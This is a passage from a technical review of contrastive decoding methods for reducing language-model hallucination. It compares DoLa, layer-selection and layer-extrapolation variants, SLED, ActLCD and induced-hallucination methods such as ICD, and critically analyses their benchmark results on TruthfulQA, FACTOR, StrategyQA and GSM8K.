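When several early readouts have almost nothing in common with the final prediction, their distances from it are all close to the maximum of 0.69, and tiny differences determine which one DoLa picks. This may explain why, in the CoNLL figures, layer 30 was the furthest from the final prediction for a quarter of the tokens in names. If predictions simply improved layer by layer, layer 30 would be one of the closest. A readout can also be distant because it is nearly flat. *PruneCD* (2025) shows one that gives every token a probability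 of around one in 100,000, and subtracting such a readout hardly changes the ranking.

### Which layers to search

DoLa looks for the layer to subtract in only part of the model. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two to four buckets and used validation data to choose one bucket for each task. LLaMA-7B has two buckets, layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, and LLaMA-65B has four buckets of 20 layers each. Within a bucket, only the even-numbered layers are candidates. Hugging Face's implementation simplifies the choice of bucket to a "low" or "high" setting.

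In validation, the last bucket worked best for *TruthfulQA* at all four LLaMA sizes, and the first bucket worked best for FACTOR and GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference between *TruthfulQA* and FACTOR to the kind of text. *TruthfulQA* answers are short and depend on a few factual words, whereas FACTOR options are long sentences made up mostly of other words. For reasoning, they suggest that the lowest layers make a good amateur because they have no reasoning ability to subtract.

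The scoring rule suggests why the amateur should be an early layer for easy words. Suppose the final layer gives "was" a probability of 0.60 and "is" 0.20. If the amateur is a late layer that already gives the same probabilities, both words score zero, and the final layer's three-to-one preference disappears. If the amateur is an early layer that gives both words the same tiny probability, the subtraction leaves the preference intact. A long sentence contains many such words, and all of them count towards its score.

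Later tests only partly support the pattern. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) repeated the bucket selection on ten models. For the four LLaMA models and Phi-2, validation again picked later layers for TruthfulQA than for FACTOR. For Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and two Gemma models, it picked the same bucket for both. For Llama 3.1 8B, it picked the early layers for TruthfulQA and the late ones for FACTOR, the reverse of the original finding. The best bucket seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the length of the answers.

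### The original results

The table gives Chuang and colleagues' 2023 results for the first generation of LLaMA models, as percentages. Ordinary decoding is on the left of each arrow and DoLa is on the right. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning from several facts.

| Model | *TruthfulQA*, true and informative | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
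| 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

DoLa's largest gains, 12 to 17 points, are in written answers to *TruthfulQA*. For the 7B model, the gain brought DoLa within three points of inference-time intervention, a method that trains on labelled *TruthfulQA* answers. Chuang and colleagues describe the FACTOR gains as 2 to 4%, but their figures range from 0.2 to 3.7 points, and the gain on the Wikipedia examples is almost zero at the two larger model sizes.

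The *TruthfulQA* gains have different causes at different model sizes. With the 7B model, refusals were already rare, and the share of true answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%, so the answers themselves improved. With the 33B model, the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while refusals, which count as true, fell from 38% to 8%. The combined score rose because the model answered most of the questions it had previously refused, and got enough of them right.

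Individual answers show both effects. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and August 2, 1776, the correct date, with DoLa. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it answered that the shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

With LLaMA-7B subtracted, the 13B model scored about as well on the combined measure as it did with DoLa. The 33B model replied "I have no comment" to 63% of the questions, and its combined score was only 36.7%. The prompt suggests this reply for uncertain cases. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model follows the prompt better than the 7B model does, and that the contrast exaggerated this difference. DoLa, which takes its amateur from inside the expert, avoided this problem.

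The multiple-choice results on *TruthfulQA* are less consistent. MC1 rose from 25.6% to 32.2% for the 7B model but changed by about a point or less at the other sizes, falling slightly at 33B. MC2 and MC3 rose much more at every size, although part of the MC2 gain comes from a softmax that Chuang and colleagues left out of the scoring.

They also had GPT-4 compare longer answers to 80 open-ended questions, and DoLa did notably better than ordinary decoding with the 13B and 33B models. This is weak evidence of factual accuracy. One of the winning answers put 7 × 10²⁵ atoms in a grain of salt, which is over 100,000 times too many for the assumed weight. GPT-4 gave that answer 8 out of 10 and called the final figure reasonable.

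With DoLa, generating a token took 6% longer for the 7B model, 8% for 13B, 7% for 33B and 1% for 65B, and peak memory use barely changed. Sakai and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B took 24% longer per *TruthfulQA* question, which they attribute to computing a readout and a divergence for every candidate layer. That is still a small increase compared with running a second model.

Much of the original result holds for some newer models. In Sakai and colleagues' tests, DoLa raised MC1 from 31.6% to 35.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30.8% to 35.1% for Mistral 7B. It also added about four points for each model on FACTOR's Wikipedia examples, but made almost no difference on the news examples. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), however, found limited additional benefit on tuned models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of layer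 contrast and found no meaningful net gain on models' confident errors.

### Dynamic, fixed and random layers

Chuang and colleagues argue that the best amateur varies from token to token, which is why DoLa chooses a layer afresh each time. They tested this against two simpler versions of the method. One uses a single fixed layer throughout, chosen on validation data, and the other picks a layer at random for each token. These are the accuracies on FACTOR's Wikipedia examples:

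| Model | No contrast | Random layer | Dynamic choice | Fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| 13B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| 33B | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| 65B | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 73.5 |

The fixed layer beat the dynamic choice at three of four model sizes here, and at all four on the news examples. On *TruthfulQA*, the fixed layer won on all three multiple-choice measures for the 7B and 13B models. At 7B, its MC3 was 40.0%, compared with 32.1% for the dynamic choice. The dynamic choice won on all three measures at 33B and on two at 65B. It had a consistent advantage only on the reasoning tasks, where it won seven of eight comparisons.

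Chuang and colleagues prefer the dynamic version mainly because it is easier to set up. Finding the best fixed layer takes 16 to 40 validation runs, while choosing a bucket takes two to four, and the best layer may not carry over to new data. For LLaMA-7B, the best fixed layer was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems but layer 2 on another, where using layer 10 lowered accuracy. This is a fair practical argument, but it doesn't show that the amateur needs to change from token to token.

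In practice it seldom does. Sakai and colleagues counted DoLa's choices for LLaMA-7B on *TruthfulQA*, where the candidates are the even-numbered layers from 16 to 30. The divergence rule picked layer 16 more than 80% of the time, so it was almost equivalent to using a fixed layer. Validation for the same model and benchmark had instead chosen layer 30, the last candidate, as the fixed layer. If a large divergence were a good sign of missing facts, the rule's usual pick should have been the better amateur. Even layer 0, the bare embeddings, gave large gains on *TruthfulQA*.

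The random version is Chuang and colleagues' main evidence that the choice of layer matters. It helped a little at 7B, but at 13B, 33B and 65B it did worse than no contrast on both parts of FACTOR. They conclude that choosing by divergence is essential, but the fixed layer contradicts this, since it ignores divergence and usually does better. Random choice may do badly because the amateur layer keeps changing. A FACTOR score adds up the contrasts for every token in a sentence, so some of the total would then reflect which layers were picked rather than which sentence is true. A rule that picks the same layer most of the time would avoid most of this noise.

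### Small models and Autocontrastive Decoding

A few months before DoLa, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) proposed another method that contrasts layers, Autocontrastive Decoding, in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*. It uses a fixed middle layer as the amateur. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and subtracted layer 12 from layer 24. They trained a new output head for layer 12 instead of applying the model's own, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They also kept the tokens below the plausibility limit, at their original probabilities.

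Gera and colleagues aimed to improve the model's writing. With greedy decoding on Wikipedia prompts, a measure of variety rose from 0.21 to 0.75, and the similarity between prompt and continuation rose from 0.59 to 0.63. Human judges rated the output slightly above that of GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, compared with 51% for GPT-2 XL. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve. Gera and colleagues suggest that if each layer moves the prediction in a consistent direction, extending that direction might estimate what a deeper model would predict. The first view extrapolates in the same way, but over model size instead of depth.

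They also list as a limitation that the method can increase hallucination. They observed this informally and give no count, but it is the opposite of what Chuang and colleagues report for LLaMA. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, and tested this explanation by applying DoLa to GPT-2 Medium. Scores fell on every measure. MC3 on *TruthfulQA* fell from 20.0% to 16.4%, and FACTOR accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia. They conjecture that a small model learns too few facts for its layers to differ much, so contrasting them can't help.

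That conjecture doesn't fully explain the results. If the layers hardly differed, the choices would have been close to random, but 20.9% on FACTOR's Wikipedia examples is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be chance. The contrast tended to favour the false sentences. The LAMBADA result also shows that GPT-2 Medium's layers differ in useful ways, at least when the early layer has a head trained for it. The untrained readout may be part of the problem.

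Another, more specific possible cause is that GPT-2, like some other models, uses the same weights for the word embeddings and the output head. In such models, a readout from layer 0 does little more than return the token the model has just read. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for this reason when they tested MPT-7B, another model, on which DoLa improved most scores. If layer 0 was among the candidates for GPT-2, the divergence rule would often have picked this useless layer as the amateur.

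Results for other small models suggest that size is an incomplete explanation. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on FACTOR from 52.4% to 40.4% for Wikipedia and from 67.7% to 46.5% for news, even though they had excluded layer 0. Phi-2, which is about the same size, gained around four points on both parts. Llama 3.2 3B, which is slightly larger and, like Gemma 2 2B, shares its embedding weights with the output head, gained five points on the Wikipedia examples.

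## Other ways to choose or replace the early layer

At every token, DoLa uses divergence to choose one early layer and subtracts it from the final layer, which it treats as the best starting point. Later methods change one or more of these choices. Most score higher than DoLa in their own tests, but the gains are often hard to compare. There is also evidence that, on a newer model, the early layer DoLa subtracts contains almost no information.

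### A nearly uniform amateur

*PruneCD* examined the readouts that DoLa subtracts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 prompts from the trivia collection TriviaQA. It measured how flat each prediction was by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t),

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The full model's predictions had an average entropy of 1.37, while the early readouts averaged 11.75. The two also disagreed about which tokens were likely. On average, fewer than one of the early readout's top 25 tokens was in the full model's top 25.

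This model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The average early readout was therefore almost uniform. If an amateur is exactly uniform over V tokens, it gives each of them a probability of 1/V, and the contrastive score becomes

log p(t) − β log(1/V) = log p(t) + β log V.

The last term is the same for every token, so the ranking doesn't change, and greedy decoding picks the same token as it would without the contrast.

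The real readouts are not quite uniform. Their average entropy is 0.012 nats below the maximum, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.15 in a readout's logits. Subtracting such a readout would typically change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about a quarter, enough to reverse their order only if they were nearly tied.

DoLa's divergence rule makes the problem worse because it tends to pick the flattest readout. On *TruthfulQA*, it nearly always chose layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31, and layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15. *PruneCD* attributes the flatness to skipping the last layers, which normally sharpen a prediction formed earlier.

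Yet DoLa clearly changed this model's written answers to *TruthfulQA*. The share of informative answers rose from 42% to 66%, and the share of true ones fell from 89% to 79%. One possible cause is the repetition penalty in DoLa's usual set-up, which divides the positive scores of tokens already in the text by 1.2. Suppose a repeated token scores 2 and a new one scores 1.5. The penalty lowers the repeated token's score to 1.67, which is still the higher of the two. But if a uniform amateur adds 10 to both scores, the penalty lowers the repeated token's score from 12 to 10, below the new token's 11.5.

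Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar side effect. A uniform amateur adds the same constant to every token's score, about 11.8 for this vocabulary at β = 1. Summing these scores over an answer as Chuang and colleagues did, without first turning them back into probabilities, gives longer answers a large bonus. A change in MC1 therefore doesn't prove that the early layer supplied any useful information.

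### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

PruneCD, the method that the paper proposes, builds its amateur by leaving out some middle layers and running all the others, including the last ones. It chooses the layers to skip in advance:

1. Find the half of the layers whose removal does least damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text.
2. Remove each of these layers in turn and measure the fall in MC1 on *TruthfulQA*.
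3. Skip the layers that caused the largest falls, up to eight of them in an 8B model.

The idea is to create the amateur by skipping layers that matter for truth but not for fluency. In the diagnostic test on TriviaQA, skipping eight middle layers gave an amateur with an average entropy of 2.27, and on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25. This amateur is weaker than the full model but still makes recognisable predictions, much like a small model from the same family.

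An amateur can also be too close to the expert. In *The Alignment Paradox*, subtracting the raw logits of layer 35 in Qwen-8B left only 1% of previously correct answers correct, presumably because that layer already favours most of those answers.

The table gives *PruneCD*'s results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages. Natural Questions consists of real search queries. The results in the last column use the same skipped layers and contrast strength for every test.

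| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD, tuned for each test | PruneCD, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthfulQA*, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 | – |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

The gains in plain recall are tiny, with half a point on TriviaQA amounting to about 55 more correct answers on 11,313 questions. The clearest improvement is on GSM8K, which requires little factual knowledge, even though the method picks its layers for their effect on truthfulness.

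In written answers to *TruthfulQA*, PruneCD scores 79.0% for truth and informativeness combined, compared with 52.6% for DoLa and 37.3% for greedy decoding. These scores overstate the improvement in knowledge, because PruneCD often writes "I have no comment" and then explains why the question is uncertain or flawed, which the judges count as both true and informative. An explained refusal may well be more useful than a bare one, but it doesn't show that the model recalled a fact.

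The method is only slightly slower than greedy decoding, because the expert and the amateur run as a batch of two. It generated 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 35.8 for greedy decoding and 30.8 for DoLa.

### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues keep the early readout but change how DoLa selects it. DoLa selects a layer using only the predicted words, so they tried using attention, the weights that a layer gives to earlier tokens when it updates the current one. They average these weights over the layer's attention heads, which each compute their own set, and test three rules. The first picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, again by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second picks the layer whose attention has the highest entropy, meaning it is spread over many tokens, and the third picks the layer whose attention has the lowest.

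For LLaMA-7B, the lowest-entropy rule raised MC3 from DoLa's 30.5% to 36.5% and MC2 from 56.5% to 62.8%, but lowered MC1 from 34.6% to 33.4%. Ordinary decoding scored 20.6% on MC3, 40.4% on MC2 and 25.3% on MC1. For Phi-2, the rule scored 4.5 points higher than DoLa on MC3 but 4.1 points lower on MC1. FACTOR scores mostly stayed close to DoLa's. The three rules took 15 to 27% longer than ordinary decoding, a range that includes DoLa's own overhead.

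On two newer models, the choice of layer made almost no difference. All three rules and DoLa scored 35.5 or 35.6% on MC1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 35.0 or 35.1% for Mistral 7B. On both models, DoLa drew its layers from the first half and the attention-divergence rule from the second half. *PruneCD*'s diagnosis would predict this result, because swapping one flat amateur for another changes nothing. But all four methods beat ordinary decoding by about four points on both models. If the readouts are flat in these base models too, most of that gain must come from something else, perhaps the bonus for longer answers.

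The researchers also tried using a single attention head to choose the layer. Head 6 of LLaMA-7B reached an MC3 of 38.4%, higher than the average over all 32 heads. It came first in three of five random samples of 100 questions, so the result isn't entirely due to chance. However, the researchers both searched for the head and tested it on *TruthfulQA*, so it might do less well on other questions.

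### Extending the prediction past the last layer

DoLa treats the final layer as fully developed. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, argue that some predictions are still changing when the model runs out of layers. Their method estimates where those predictions were heading before it subtracts the amateur:

1. Measure the divergence between the last two layers' predictions, and between the two before that. Continue only if the two divergences differ by more than a set proportion.
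2. Among the likeliest tokens, keep those whose probability rises or falls steadily over roughly the last ten layers.
3. Fit a straight line to each token's probability against layer number, and read off its value about five layers beyond the end of the model.
4. Rescale the new probabilities so that these tokens remain the likeliest, though their order may change.

Linear extrapolation has the same weakness over layers as over model size. Das and colleagues found that extrapolating by a few layers helped, but extrapolating much further made scores drop quickly.

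One method uses the early layer with the lowest entropy as the amateur for TruthfulQA, whose questions its paper calls open-ended, and the one with the highest entropy for FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K. The highest-entropy rule selects the flattest readout, which *PruneCD* describes as useless as an amateur. On those three benchmarks, the method beat DoLa at every model size, but usually by less than 1.5 points.

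The new method's largest gain was on *TruthfulQA* with LLaMA-7B, where it scored 36.1% on MC1, compared with DoLa's 32.2%. It also beat DoLa at 13B and 65B, but at 33B it scored 29.9%, below both DoLa and ordinary decoding. On written answers, its combined score was 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than DoLa's at all four sizes.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the extrapolation. For LLaMA-7B, choosing the amateur by entropy without extrapolating gave about the same MC1 as DoLa (32.7%) and a lower MC3. Adding extrapolation to DoLa's choice of layer raised its MC1 to 34.3%. Extrapolating every token, including those with no steady trend, lowered the full method's score from 36.1% to 30.5%. The method normally changes about 10% of tokens on TruthfulQA and fewer elsewhere, so it takes only 8% longer than greedy decoding, compared with 6% for DoLa.

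He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, also use linear regression, but fit it to the logits. They report gains over their baseline of up to 4.9% on *TruthfulQA*, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. These are the best cases, so they are weak evidence of what a typical model would gain.

### Using all the layers

Relying on one early layer is risky if its readout is noisy or flat. *SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) proposes Self Logits Evolution Decoding, which uses evidence from every layer to adjust the final logits. For each early layer, the method estimates which tokens the logits were moving towards between that layer and the last. Averaging these estimates over layers gives m(t), an estimate of the probabilities that the model's stored knowledge would support.

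SLED then takes one small step that brings the final prediction p(t) closer to m(t). It measures the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose slope with respect to a token's logit is p(t) − m(t). The update is therefore

new logit = old logit + r × (m(t) − p(t)),

where r sets the size of the step. A token rises if the layers jointly support it more than the final prediction does. Since m and p both lie between 0 and 1, no logit can move by more than r. This makes SLED gentler than DoLa, which can give a plausible token a very large bonus if the amateur considers it unlikely. The method applies the update only to the tokens with the highest final logits.

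Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, give an example that fits poorly with the reasoning behind DoLa. A shop takes 10% off a purchase of six toys at 10 tokens each. After "6 x 10", the final layer predicts "=", which would leave out the discount, but many middle layers predict another "x". They describe SLED as a weighted average of the layers' predictions that restores the "x". If DoLa subtracted one of those middle layers, it would make the "x" less likely, because it penalises tokens to which the early layer gives high probability.

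They report that SLED improves accuracy by up to 16% over both the original model and DoLa on two difficult datasets, using models including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and that it takes about 4% longer than DoLa. In an outside test, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, first reproduced SLED's published StrategyQA and GSM8K scores for LLaMA-2 to within about 0.6 points, so their implementation appears to be sound. On five newer models, however, SLED changed GSM8K accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.8 points compared with greedy decoding. Its combined *TruthfulQA* score was about the same as greedy decoding's on three of these models, 2.6 points lower on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 14 points lower on GLM-4.

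The poor results may be partly due to the settings. These researchers tuned SLED on GSM8K, which may not suit *TruthfulQA*. The method is also sensitive to step size. Raising the rate from 2 to 3 cut Llama 3.1's GSM8K accuracy from 56.7% to 36.7%. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they report 69.0%, below greedy decoding's 70.4%, but another setting in their search matched greedy decoding.

### Applying the contrast only at some tokens

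The same researchers object to applying the contrast at every token. In one of their examples, a maths problem, DoLa starts calculating in the first sentence, where the model only needed to restate the question. Their method, ActLCD, uses a small trained network to turn DoLa's subtraction on or off before each token, based on hidden states and logits from several layers.

To create the network's training labels, GPT-4o compared wrong answers with reference answers and marked the false words. The network first learns to imitate these labels, then trains by reinforcement learning. At a marked token, the reward is 1 for turning the contrast on and −5 for leaving it off. At an unmarked token, it is 2 for leaving the contrast off and −1 for turning it on. The heavy penalty for misses raised the network's recall from 61% to 91%. However, a marked token shows only that the answer went wrong there,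 and the reward doesn't check whether the subtraction would have produced the right word.

ActLCD beat both greedy decoding and DoLa on TruthfulQA's combined score, StrategyQA and GSM8K for all five general models. With Llama 3.1, StrategyQA accuracy was 67.8% for greedy decoding, 69.2% for DoLa and 75.3% for ActLCD, and GSM8K accuracy was 56.0%, 56.2% and 63.2%, respectively. Results for long answers were less consistent and came from only 120 prompts. ActLCD took 3 to 5% longer than DoLa, which was itself slow in these tests, and between 7% (DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and 62% (GLM-4) longer than greedy decoding.

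A simple confidence threshold doesn't work as well as the trained network. When the researchers applied the contrast only where the model was confident, StrategyQA accuracy for Llama 3.1 fell to between 61% and 67%, below greedy decoding. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, instead applied the contrast only where the model was uncertain, with a prediction entropy of at least 1. They asked eight models to recommend software packages in four programming languages and counted names that don't exist. Invented names averaged 25.6% of recommendations with greedy decoding, 33.8% with the entropy threshold and 38.0% with DoLa.

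Two DeepSeek-Coder models account for most of that difference. Without them, the averages are 21.7%, 25.2% and 23.1%. Djire and colleagues call their version Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding (ActLCD), but it replaces the trained network with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't test the original method. In the original ActLCD paper's package test, the trained version had the lowest rate of invented names in 17 of 18 comparisons across nine models.

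Two methods from September 2026 also try to decide when to intervene. *Route, Don't Fix* (2026), tested on clinical answers, decides once per question. It uses the way the logits move through the late layers to choose either greedy decoding or a correction such as DoLa or DeLTa, and needs no labels or extra samples. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) works during generation and takes its signals from a span of layers it identifies as important for facts. It criticises DoLa, SLED and ActLCD for adjusting every step without checking whether an error is likely, although ActLCD trains a network to make that decision.

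### Which gains can be compared

The ActLCD and PruneCD experiments both include Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, so their baselines can be checked against each other. The first three columns of scores come from the ActLCD experiments and the last three from the PruneCD experiments.

| Test | Greedy | DoLa | ActLCD | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthfulQA*, truth × informativeness | 37.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
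| StrategyQA | 73.5 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 71.0 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K | 53.2 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

The ActLCD and PruneCD baselines are close enough on StrategyQA and GSM8K for a rough comparison. Neither method gains much on StrategyQA, and ActLCD gains more on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the greedy scores for the same model differ by 22 points, enough that greedy decoding in one paper outscores ActLCD in the other. The ActLCD paper used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while the PruneCD paper used two fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models, so the TruthfulQA scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within each paper.

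Neither combined score is comparable with the original DoLa results, because the two papers multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, whereas Chuang and colleagues counted the answers that were both true and informative. For LLaMA-33B with ordinary decoding, multiplying would give 43% instead of 31.7%.

The problem with the older LLaMA results is that the papers use different DoLa baselines. Das and colleagues list the DoLa scores from the original paper, while Sakai and colleagues reran DoLa. For LLaMA-7B, Sakai and colleagues' scores for ordinary decoding are close to the original ones, but their MC2 for DoLa is 56.5%, compared with 63.8% in Das and colleagues' table. The best attention rule reached 62.8%, which is well above the first DoLa baseline and slightly below the second. The attention rules and the entropy-guided method therefore can't be ranked by their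 published MC2 scores.

The methods also differ in how much they learn from labelled answers. DoLa uses validation questions only to choose a bucket of layers. PruneCD uses TruthfulQA labels to decide which layers to skip, and ActLCD trains a network on GPT-4o's marks. Some of their advantage over DoLa may come from this extra supervision, especially on TruthfulQA. This is less of a concern for the other benchmarks, because PruneCD with a single configuration still beat greedy decoding on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, StrategyQA and GSM8K for all three Llama models, though the gains outside GSM8K were at most about two points.

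## View three: subtract a model made to hallucinate

Small models and early layers are less accurate than the expert, but they don't necessarily assign high probability to the particular falsehoods the expert would generate. On the third view, the best amateur is one that makes the errors to be removed. Researchers therefore train or prompt a model to hallucinate, and they subtract its predictions from those of the original model.

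As with a smaller amateur, this works only if the two models make similar errors. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the number of times Derrick Rose was named the NBA's most valuable player (once). The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Answer | Expert | Amateur with the same error | Ratio | Amateur with a different error | Ratio |
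|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.1 |

Subtracting the first amateur corrects the expert's answer from "Two" to "One". The second amateur is wrong roughly as often as the first, but it gives the highest probability to "Three", so subtracting it leaves "Two" ahead of "One".

### Induce-then-Contrast Decoding

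Zhang and colleagues call their method Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD). It has three steps:

1. Collect false examples. For *TruthfulQA*, they took 10,000 questions with false answers from HaluEval, a collection of errors that ChatGPT wrote on request. For *FActScore*, they had ChatGPT change the facts in 3,500 Wikipedia biographies.
2. Train Llama 2 7B Base to give these false answers, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
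3. Run this weak model alongside the expert, Llama 2 7B Chat, and score each token by b log p_E(t) − log p_A(t).

On *TruthfulQA* they set b to 1 and turned the plausibility limit off, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. On *FActScore* they set the limit to 0.1 and b to 2, equivalent to a contrast strength of β = 1.

Another version needs no training. The amateur is the chat model itself, instructed in the system prompt to be dishonest and share false information.

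The table gives their *TruthfulQA* results. The expert is the 7B chat model except in the third row, where it is the 13B one.

| Amateur | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| Early layer (DoLa) | 33.0 | 60.8 | 29.5 |
| 7B Chat, subtracted from 13B Chat | 28.2 | 54.9 | 29.8 |
| 7B Chat with a dishonest prompt | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| 7B Base, no further training | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
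| 7B Base trained on 294 real errors | 39.2 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| 7B Base trained on 1,000 artificial errors | 39.1 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| 7B Base trained on 10,000 artificial errors | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

The full method raised MC1 by 8.7 points, while DoLa and the contrast between model sizes both lowered it. The same 7B amateur also helped larger experts, raising MC1 from 37.7% to 51.0% for Llama 2 70B Chat. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the expert, ICD raised MC1 from 39.1% to 58.5%, about GPT-4's score at the time.

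On *FActScore*, ICD raised the share of the 7B model's statements that Wikipedia supports from 63.8% to 66.3%. The 70B chat model scored 64.4%, and DoLa lowered the 7B model's score to 61.3%. The 7B model wrote biographies for only about 180 of the 500 people and declined the rest, so a gain of 2.5 points is modest evidence. GPT-4 compared 80 pairs of biographies and judged the ICD version more factual in 32 and less factual in 17. Reversing the contrast produced fluent biographies full of invented facts, so the difference between the two models is related to truth.

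The method roughly doubles the computation because a second model has to run at every token. Zhang and colleagues report that generation takes about 1.6 times as long. In a later test from the RCD paper (described below), it took 2.9 times as long.

### What the successors change

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, add a third model. They train one copy of Llama 2 Base on false responses and another on true ones, and score each token by

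p_E(t) × p_true(t)^β / p_false(t)^γ.

A token's score therefore rises if the truthful comparator gives it a high probability and falls if the hallucinatory one does. The training set has 30,000 instructions from HaluEval and 10,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Because errors in a summary differ from errors in a dialogue, each comparator contains four sets of LoRA weights, and a small gate adjusts each set's contribution to the kind of instruction.

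On *TruthfulQA*, nearly all of the benefit comes from subtracting the hallucinatory comparator. MC1 was 50.7% with both comparators, 48.4% without the truthful one and 39.5% without the hallucinatory one. The truthful comparator mattered more in a test of spotting false statements in dialogues. Removing it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.8% to 54.6%, while removing the hallucinatory one lowered it to 62.1%.

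Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, worried that a weak model trained on a limited set of errors merely memorises them. Their method, RCD, makes the training harder. For each false example, it finds the small change to the input's word vectors that would most reduce the probability of the false answer. It then trains the model to give that answer with both the original and the altered input. Using random changes of the same kind instead cut MC1 to 38.3%, so the direction of the change matters.

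RCD's best MC1 was 50.1%, but the comparison with ICD is uneven. Sheng and colleagues trained the weak model on several HaluEval subsets and reported the best result for each benchmark. For *TruthfulQA*, the best result came from training on false summaries. When the weak model was trained on false answers to questions, as in ICD, RCD's MC1 was 43.1%, below ICD's 46.3%. RCD also multiplied the weak model's log-probabilities by 1.6, whereas the ICD scores match those that Zhang and colleagues published with equal weights.

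*DHI* (Diverse Hallucination Induction) uses no false examples. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) started from the correct answers in HaluEval and had GPT-4o expand each into a full sentence, which gave 9,196 training examples. They changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises, for the words that state the answer. They also stopped later words from attending to those words during training, so that the change would not disrupt the rest of the sentence.

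The printed formula reduces the weight of correct answers in the loss, although the paper describes the new loss as penalizing them. An ordinary loss adds −log p for every word. The formula then adds (1 − α) log p for each answer word, which leaves −α log p. (This α is separate from the plausibility limit.) For any α above zero, the model still learns the correct answer, but more slowly. At the best setting, α = 0.05, each answer word has a twentieth of its usual weight.

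Guo and colleagues report that DHI scores 41.9% on MC1, 72.6% on MC2 and 45.0% on MC3, ahead of ICD on all three. However, they list ICD's MC1 as 40.5%, while Zhang and colleagues originally reported 46.3%, which is 4.4 points above DHI's score. On *FActScore*, DHI reached 68.1%, 1.8 points above ICD, and the model answered slightly more often.

### Do the induced errors match natural ones?

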